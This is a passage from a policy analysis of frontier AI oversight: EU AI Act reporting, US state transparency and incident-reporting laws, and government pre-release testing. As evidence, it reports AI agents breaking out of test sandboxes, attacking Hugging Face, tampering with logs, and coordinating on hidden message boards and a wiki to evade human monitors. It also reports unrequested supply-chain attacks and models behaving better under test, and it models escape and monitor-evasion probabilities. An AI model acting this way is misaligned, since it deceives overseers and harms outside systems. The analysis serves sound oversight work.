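A hypothetical company with two billion dollars in yearly revenue is training its first frontier model in 2028. The training run takes 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to trigger both the EU's law and the states' laws. The company notifies the European Commission on 15 March and releases the model on 1 September.

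Article 53 of the AI Act requires the company to write technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The company must also give information about the model to firms that want to build it into their own products, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* sets out. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sees the technical documentation only if it asks.

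Because the model is above the EU's compute threshold, the company must also assess and reduce its systemic risks under Article 55. The Act gives little detail on how to do this, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) provides it for companies that choose to sign.

A signatory in this position would have to complete its safety framework by 12 April, four weeks after its notice, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must define tiers of risk, explain which risks the company would accept and describe the safeguards for each tier. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. Officials could use these forecasts to find experts and computers before such a model arrives, although a company may forecast too late a date to avoid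 alarming them.

The model report is due when the company releases the model. It must contain:

- why the company considers the risks acceptable, and what would make that reasoning fail;
- how the company has used the model itself, including to develop or oversee other models;
- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, how testers got the model to perform at its best, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
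- the safeguards and their limitations;
- reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. CSET covers these four in its guide to the chapter. Signatories must also look for other risks.

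These requirements are demanding, and the random samples let officials see some of the evidence for themselves, but five samples are very unlikely to include rare behaviour. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six break-ins. Five of those runs chosen at random would have had about a 0.02 per cent chance of including one. The code also requires a developer to hand over any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more samples, but these provisions help only if the developer notices the important run or the Office suspects that there is one.

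The report is also due late. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can file an interim report and delay the full one by up to 15 business days, so officials might receive the full test results three weeks after the public got the model. The company must later update the report if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, for example because of a near miss. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months even if those reasons still hold.

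The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list in September 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that has not signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Such a company has not promised to file a model report with fixed contents on a fixed date, so the Commission may have to ask for the information. The Commission has been able to enforce such requests since 2 August 2026.

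### The same model in the American states

In California, the company would have to publish its safety framework and, by 1 September, a transparency report on the model. A large developer's report gives the basic facts and summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

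| Document | When it is due | Who receives it | What the company may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Ready by release, then kept up to date | AI Office, on request | Nothing that the Act requires; officials must protect trade secrets |
| EU safety framework | 12 April, then five business days to share it | AI Office; a public summary if necessary | Nothing from the AI Office |
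| EU model report | 1 September, or up to 15 business days later | AI Office; a public summary if necessary | Only what national security laws require |
| California safety framework | Once the company is a large frontier developer | The public | Trade secrets, and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| California transparency report | 1 September | The public | The same |

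Under California law, a company that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. State officials therefore normally see the same redacted text as the public, though they also receive summaries of risks from internal use.

New York imposes similar duties. According to National Law Review, Illinois requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A large developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the change and the reasons for it.

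All three states can penalise false statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois. Illinois and California protect statements that a developer made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This rule is sensible because honest experts disagree about these risks, but it means an overconfident assessment will rarely be unlawful. A developer can also stay within the law by summarising a worrying test in a few bland words.

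### What a system card contains

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted customers can use Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both is more than 200 pages long, and Anthropic did most of the testing itself.

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but judges, with some uncertainty, that it falls short of CB-2.

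The evidence was mixed. The model scored 0.58 on a virology test with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. When specialists tried to plan attacks with its help, two chemistry experts found it about as useful as a knowledgeable colleague, and a third gave it zero out of four. Five teams of biologists and AI experts also planned how to protect crops against an engineered pathogen, and graders could not reliably tell which plans came from teams with relevant specialists. That result seems uncomfortably close to the CB-2 definition, though five teams is a very small sample. Anthropic ruled out CB-2 mainly because the model had few original ideas and made mistakes that only experts would catch.

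Anthropic also concluded that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of its AI research, though it reported a fourfold rise in staff productivity for Mythos Preview. The two claims may be consistent, because faster engineers may still have to wait for computing power, but outsiders would need Anthropic's internal records to tell.

The most informative change was to Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which it raised from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after the disclosures about models' behaviour in cyber tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, still described the alignment risk of Fable 5 as very low, although by that day the company's staff had found the six break-ins in its test records. Anthropic changed the rating in response to incidents, so a government that relied on the earlier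 cards would have had no warning of them.

| Finding in the September card | Basis | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.58 on the virology test | A test from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Yes, with the questions and a version of the model that does not refuse them |
| CB-2 not reached | Tests, expert ratings and Anthropic's judgement | Partly; other experts could repeat the exercises and disagree |
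| No sustained doubling of research speed | Internal measurements; METR's outside tests were consistent | Only METR's part |
| Model worked around safety controls in under 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs | Anthropic's internal monitoring | No |
| Model exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment | An outside partner's observation | Yes, by the partner |
| Misalignment risk "low" | Anthropic's overall argument | The reasoning, but not all the evidence |

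At a rate of 0.01 per cent, there could be nearly 10,000 events in 100 million outputs. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal. An outsider would have to read the logs to judge whether that is right.

Outsiders can check more when a developer shares private evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it had its own measurements and access to unpublished material from Anthropic. Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and a regulator that reads only the published card does not have it.

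### Comparing the quality of disclosures

Other developers disclose much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual study that scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, found that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may be because the researchers revised their indicators and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which the new entrants cannot explain. The researchers attribute the pattern mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

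Customers seem to have some influence on what developers disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that four companies selling mainly to businesses scored, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. But the index covers many subjects besides severe risk, including training data and usage, so a developer could earn a high score and still reveal little about whether its model might help someone make a weapon.

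There are large differences in safety testing too. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150-page card with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies described tests without giving the results. In *GPT 5.5*, he called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" beside Anthropic's. These are one commentator's impressions, and a bad result can be hard to find in a long card, but missing results make a developer's conclusions hard to check.

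Some model cards have come late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card weeks later. OpenAI released o3-pro that June without a separate card and referred readers to the one for o3, because o3-pro was the same underlying model run for longer on each answer. Extra computing at the time of use can be a reason to update a model report under the EU's code. Under California's law, the developer would first have to decide whether the model was "substantially modified".

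In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the company's own framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that it had not put in place. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If the wording is ambiguous, the commitment will be hard to enforce even though SB 53 makes it binding.

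### Who checks the filings

In Europe, the AI Office checks companies' filings. The chairs who led drafting of the EU's safety chapter urged the Commission in July 2025 to expand the Office's safety unit to 100 people, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following developments at the frontier. They had written the chapter for only about five to 15 companies, but a small staff could still struggle to read every evaluation result, let alone repeat the tests.

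From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors for an annual audit, according to National Law Review. The auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. They assess the company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted audit report and send them to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

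California's two auditor laws of September 2026 should help officials recognise a competent auditor. In both states the company still pays the auditor, but a state agency could reduce the pressure this puts on the auditor by assigning auditors and collecting the fee itself.

Federal checks depend on promises. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 includes a commitment to hire external auditors, but the government cannot enforce that commitment in court. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised that the company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

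Embedded evaluators could see intermediate versions of a model and talk to engineers while a problem was still developing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack came to OpenAI only after the attack was over. An evaluator already working there in May might have heard about the agents' message board, but a government would learn of it only if the evaluator could report to officials without the company's permission.

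### Dangers outside the framework

A compliance audit compares what a company did with what it promised in its framework. If the framework requires tests for biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research, the auditor can confirm that staff ran them all and that a senior manager approved the results. But the company could pass the audit while its agents were teaching one another to evade their monitors, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki, if the framework included no test for that.

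Penalties may also encourage narrow frameworks. Illinois's Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises few and vague. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices California must make.

The EU's code addresses part of this problem by requiring signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether they followed their framework and whether it is still adequate for the risks of their models. Signatories make this assessment themselves, which is a weakness. Illinois's auditors will be independent, but their main task is to assess compliance and controls. It would be best for an independent auditor to examine adequacy too, and to be allowed to investigate risks that the company had not listed.

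Even a narrower audit can uncover an unforeseen danger if the auditor examines internal controls closely, because a good procedure for reporting strange observations works whether or not anyone predicted them. An auditor at OpenAI in early June 2026 could have asked what on-call staff should do when agents get around a restriction, and who compares alerts from different teams. The answers might have exposed the weakness that let the company resume its cyber tests on 7 July. A yearly audit would have helped only if it took place before then and covered research systems as well as released products.

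## Government testing before release

A government that tests a model before release can see what the model does, whereas an auditor mostly examines what the company has written and done. Officials see bad results even if the developer would have preferred to keep them quiet. But in the United States and the United Kingdom, the developer decides which model to hand over and on what terms, and those terms largely determine what the testers can find.

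### What the terms of access change

Governments can get access to a model months before release or only days before. Early testing leaves the developer time to fix problems and the government time to protect its own systems, but the developer is still changing the model. A model tested late is close to the final product, but by then the company has probably chosen a launch date and will resist moving it. An early test followed by a shorter one on the final version would avoid both problems.

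The length of access limits how rare a failure testers can detect. Suppose one run of an agent takes a day and the testers can manage 50 runs at once. In 30 days they would complete 1,500 runs. If they saw no failures, they could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 500. In a week they would complete 350 runs and could rule out only rates above about 1 in 120. Testers also need time to learn how to get the best performance from an unfamiliar model, so a rushed test tends to understate its abilities.

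Safeguards can hide a dangerous ability almost completely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and add separate filters, called classifiers, to block many of the rest. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 30 per cent of attempts, but its safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts. Testers would succeed about 0.3 per cent of the time, and would have a 55 per cent chance of failing every time in 200 attempts. With the safeguards off, they would succeed about 60 times. A government needs to test the model without safeguards to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy, and with safeguards to find out how well they work.

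Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent also leaves a record of each step it takes. Testers who see only the final answer can miss the most important part of what the model did. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight, where someone who checks only the booking can't tell whether the agent made a huge mistake along the way. In a hacking test, that mistake might be an attack on a computer outside the exercise.

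Testers with access to the model's weights can also train the model further, as an attacker with a stolen copy might, or study its internal activity for signs that it treats tests differently from real work. Developers have good reason not to send the weights to a government, since anyone who stole them from its computers would have the whole model. Testers could instead do this work on the developer's machines.

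The parties must also agree on who may publish the results. If the developer can veto publication, foreign governments and customers learn only what it chooses to reveal, and other experts can't check the test. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of a successful attack would help attackers. But testers should at least be free to inform other parts of their own government, so that a warning doesn't stall in one agency, as OpenAI's Medicare notice did.

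### CAISI and its agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

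CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that all five major American laboratories were now taking part, but that count leaves out Meta.

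NIST's 5 May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes fairly deep access. CAISI can examine models before and after release, and developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and a group of government experts called the TRAINS Taskforce gives feedback.

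The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This is useful for dangers such as nuclear weapons, where testers may need secret knowledge to write the questions and mark the answers. The count of 40 evaluations gives little indication of how thorough they were or whether any led a developer to delay a model. NIST mentions voluntary product improvements but gives no examples.

CAISI has been unstable since then. The administration had already pushed out one director, Collin Burns, in April after four days. Burns was a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November CAISI still had no permanent head, and AP put its budget at $10 million a year,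 about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen, but CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so it has little protection if the White House dislikes its findings.

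### What Executive Order 14409 asks

In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, working with other officials, 60 days to complete two tasks. They had to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and design a voluntary framework through which developers could:

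- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that allowed two days of testing would still comply with the order. The period is tied to release, so the company may have been using the model internally for months before the period begins. The order calls for protecting the developer's intellectual property and limiting disclosure, but it sets no rules on whether testers get a version without safeguards, see the model's reasoning or have access to its weights.

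The NSA's process measures what a model can do if someone directs it to hack. A government also needs to know what the model does when nobody has asked it to hack, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A test of skill alone would not distinguish between two equally skilled models, even though they could behave very differently without such a request.

An earlier draft of the order would have required a review of 90 days before release and given the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web. Trump called off the signing on 21 May over concerns that the order could weaken America's advantage in AI.

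Even the weaker version gives the NSA considerable discretion, because its director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside the process can catch an error. Liu suggests that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money, so they are better placed than an auditor paid by the developer.

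### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the voluntary AI testing framework by its August deadline, a White House official said, and talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

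The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared on 10 September, and when Conner wrote about it in October. There is a good case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to pass them. It is harder to justify hiding how long the tests last, which versions the testers examine and what happens after a bad result, because outsiders need those facts to judge whether the testing was serious.

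| Term | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before public release, and afterwards | Before release to trusted partners |
| How long | No period announced | Up to 30 days |
| Safeguards | Frequently reduced or removed | Not specified |
| Reasoning and weights | Not announced | Not specified |
| Subject | National security, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Advanced cyber capabilities |
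| Publication | CAISI has stopped publishing | Classified benchmarks and limits on disclosure |

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary review period and trusted-partner scheme could become de facto obligations. The government can already stop a model without a testing law. In June it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

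### Bills to make testing compulsory

No federal bill to require testing before release had become law by November 2026. Several current proposals differed in who would do the testing and what would happen after a bad result.

Senate negotiators spent September debating a "duty of care", which would require AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The federal courts would also have a role, according to Rozen (*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). The draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If it overrode those laws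 without replacing their reporting duties, the federal government could lose some of the information it would need to block unsafe models.

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for a law that would give the federal government a role in testing AI models (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). The House already had a bill called the FRONTIER Act. The separate proposal for mandatory CAISI testing would let the government examine models but not block their release.

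Anthropic has its own draft, which its representatives pitched to lawmakers that month. Under its main terms, as reported by Politico and relayed by CNA, developers would have to test their frontier models and have them independently evaluated. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an "imminent" risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

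The listed risks involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and they must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. These are the right risks to cover, but "imminent" is a poor standard for unlikely catastrophes. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping to cause a pandemic would be extremely dangerous, yet an evaluator could honestly conclude that no disaster was imminent. A bill aimed at early warning should require evaluators to report serious findings well before a disaster is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

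### What AISI found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on agreements, since no statute entitles it to examine a model. Its results from 2026 illustrate what a government can learn this way.

AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a computer network. The model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and a newer version did so in 6 of 10. With so few runs, the first version's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The test is weak evidence that the newer version was better, because two equally able versions would still produce a gap this large in its favour nearly one time in five by chance. It is strong evidence that both versions could sometimes complete the whole attack.

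Even three successes matter to a government worried about autonomous cyberattacks, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once. At a success rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success. But a simulation cannot fully reproduce a real network, where defenders may notice the first attempt and block the next. The result also measures only the model's ability, not how often it would attack anything without instructions.

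In a set of 122 runs in July 2026, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. They occurred in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. An inspector who read 35 such runs at random would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unsanctioned action. For the same chance of finding one of Anthropic's six break-ins, an inspector would have had to read about 55,000 runs. The two counts measure different things, because an unsanctioned action need not be a break-in. Still, minor violations are much easier to find than serious ones, and a government could treat them as near misses.

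In September AISI reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, compromising software that other systems depended on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside the scope of its task. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

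This is probably the most useful of the three results, because it concerns what a model did without being told to and allows a comparison between two models. It came from a simulation with some safeguards off, so it doesn't mean that nearly a third of the released model's tasks would end in an attack. The comparison also shows that small tests can miss the behaviour. Ten runs would have had a 97 per cent chance of revealing it in Astra but only about a 48 per cent chance in Sol, the older model, so a government that stopped there could easily have concluded that Sol never did this.

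### From common failures to rare disasters

All of these behaviours were fairly common. If AISI's 122 runs had shown none of them, that would have ruled out only rates above about 2.5 per cent, which is far too high a limit to be reassuring about a catastrophe. A government learns more about tail risk when testers break a possible disaster into steps and measure each one.

Suppose an agent attempts an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, its isolated environment fails to contain 1 attempt in 1,000, and monitoring misses 1 escape in 10. If the steps are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape in any one run is:

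0.292 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.00003, or about 1 in 34,000

Testers would need roughly 100,000 complete runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the whole sequence at least once, but they could measure each step separately with a few thousand tests per step. Measuring the steps separately assumes that the failures are independent, but an agent clever enough to escape may also be better than average at avoiding the monitors. If monitoring missed half of the escapes instead of a tenth, the risk would be five times as high. Testers therefore need to study how the failures are correlated, which requires access to the model, the logs and the developer's monitoring system.

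### What a pre-release test leaves out

After a test, a developer can change the model by training it further, connecting new tools or letting it compute for longer on each answer. CAISI's agreements allow tests after release, but someone has to decide which changes justify a new test. The developer knows the most about those changes but has less reason than anyone to want another delay.

Testing tied to release also omits models that a company keeps for itself, such as the research model in the Hugging Face attack, unless the company offers them. Developers have let CAISI examine some unreleased models, but a government can't assume that these include the most worrying ones.

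A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so finding no bad behaviour in a test is less informative than finding some.

Government testers run capable agents with weakened safeguards, so they also have to avoid causing the kind of accident they are testing for. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISI drew on its own experience of secure testing to develop them. One practice is to confirm containment before letting agents resume work, which would have helped at OpenAI in early July.

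### Should access be compulsory?

Under voluntary testing, a developer can refuse testing for a dangerous model even if it cooperates on every safe one. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups similarly argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. Applying the same rules to every developer would also be fairer to those that cooperate, because a company that waits 30 days for testers loses time to any rival that doesn't.

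The case for relying on goodwill is that developers have already given CAISI more than a legislature might think to require, including models with their safeguards removed. If a statute required access, lawyers could argue over what "access" means until a short testing period had expired.

A good example of voluntary disclosure came in December, when the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems, according to AP's *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). Officials and companies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, CNA reported. The government learned of the discoveries in time to call for stronger encryption, even though no federal testing law existed. But the weakness was in other people's systems, so the companies had far less reason to hide it than they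 would have to hide a failure to control their own agents.

Cooperation with a powerful government is not entirely voluntary. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware, though a federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". A developer in that position may agree to testing because it fears the consequences of refusing. It may also hesitate to share a worrying result with officials who could use it in an unrelated dispute. A statute limiting how agencies could use test results would protect developers as well as the public.

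The stronger case is for compulsory access that leaves room for deeper cooperation. The European Commission already has a legal power to evaluate models. An American or British law could require developers to give government testers a minimum period of access to internal models as well as those approaching release. Developers could also have to provide complete records of what agents did and a version of the model without safeguards, and allow a repeat test after a major change.

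A right of access is of little use without enough staff and computers to carry out the tests. If CAISI spent its whole budget of 10 million dollars on 20 evaluations a year, each would get half a million dollars to cover salaries, computing and secure facilities. OpenAI has itself urged policymakers to increase the centre's funding. A testing law that left the budget unchanged would probably lead to more tests, each too short to find the most important failures.

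## Duties to report incidents

Some failures appear only after a government's testers have finished, or in models that no government tests. A duty to report incidents requires the developer to tell an authority about certain events after they happen. California and the European Union already impose such duties, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027. But California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

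### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty has to define which events a developer must report, what it must know before the reporting period begins, how long that period lasts, and who receives the report. The table sets out the main rules. The California rules come from the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York rules from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois rules from National Law Review's guide.

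| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | Much the same four | "Serious incidents" involving health, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | Learning enough to reasonably believe it | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
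| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

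Many of the duties in the Illinois act start only in 2028, but National Law Review gives no later date for incident reports, so the duty to report incidents appears to start when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice sets deadlines for its signatories. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. Infrastructure disruptions have a shorter deadline than deaths, perhaps because officials can still limit an outage that is spreading.

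How a law defines the start of the reporting period may matter more than the period's length. A developer in California could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until somebody recognises it as one. In New York, the period can start earlier, when the company learns facts that would lead a reasonable person to conclude that an incident has occurred. New York's wording better fits what happened at OpenAI, where several employees each knew part of what the agents were doing before anyone saw its significance.

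In an emergency, developers in California and New York must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, and any such authority will do, including a law enforcement agency. A developer could therefore comply by calling the local police, and the state office that handles AI incidents might not find out until the ordinary deadline.

Incident reports in California and New York can be very short. Both states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Signatories to the EU's code must also investigate the cause, send updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

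New York and Illinois penalise only large developers for failing to report. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no revenue would have to report incidents, but would face no such penalty if it didn't.

California and New York may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. New York would still receive a copy of every report. California's law does not require copies, so the state might stop receiving incident reports directly if it recognised a federal rule.

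### Hugging Face under California's definition

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly don't fit:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have suffered an injury, so it makes no difference whether the agents touched any weights.
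- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The agents' conduct fits the statute's description of an unsupervised cyberattack, but the harm was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again without any injury.

The remaining kind of incident requires no injury or damage. It involves a frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

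The office probably reasoned that the agents hacked because they were taking a hacking test. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the model's guardrails because it believed the test environment was isolated. An official could add that the agents were trying to get a better score, and that cheating on a test doesn't show that a model has become more likely to cause mass deaths. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

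On the opposite reading, "this behavior" means deception. The exception for evaluations then doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would deceive it. Agents left one another messages on an unsanctioned board and tampered with logs. The statute lists evading a developer's control as one of the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents doing so together seems to be evidence that the risk is higher than people had thought.

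The contrary reading of the exception for evaluations is at least as good as the official one. It is harder to settle whether the agents demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, because the statute sets no baseline for measuring an increase. There is also a factual question about whether the research model behind most of the activity had crossed the compute threshold required to count as a frontier model.

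Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, so there was much less public evidence of deception then. In its later answer, the office treats the case as a cybersecurity matter, although the part of the definition that fits best concerns deception. Under that part, the German wiki may be a stronger case than Hugging Face, since agents on the wiki exchanged advice on hiding from their human monitors. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki either.

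If OpenAI had a duty to report, its deadline would have been 4 August, counting from 20 July, when staff connected the agents with the break-in. OpenAI told the public before that deadline.

### The same facts in New York and the European Union

New York's act was not yet in force in July 2026, but its definition would have led to the same argument. Counting from 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July. If the facts known to OpenAI's staff on 5 July had been enough for a reasonable belief, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But it is doubtful that those facts were enough. Responders knew then that someone had taken control of a software store, and a lawyer could reasonably say that this alone did not suggest a catastrophic risk.

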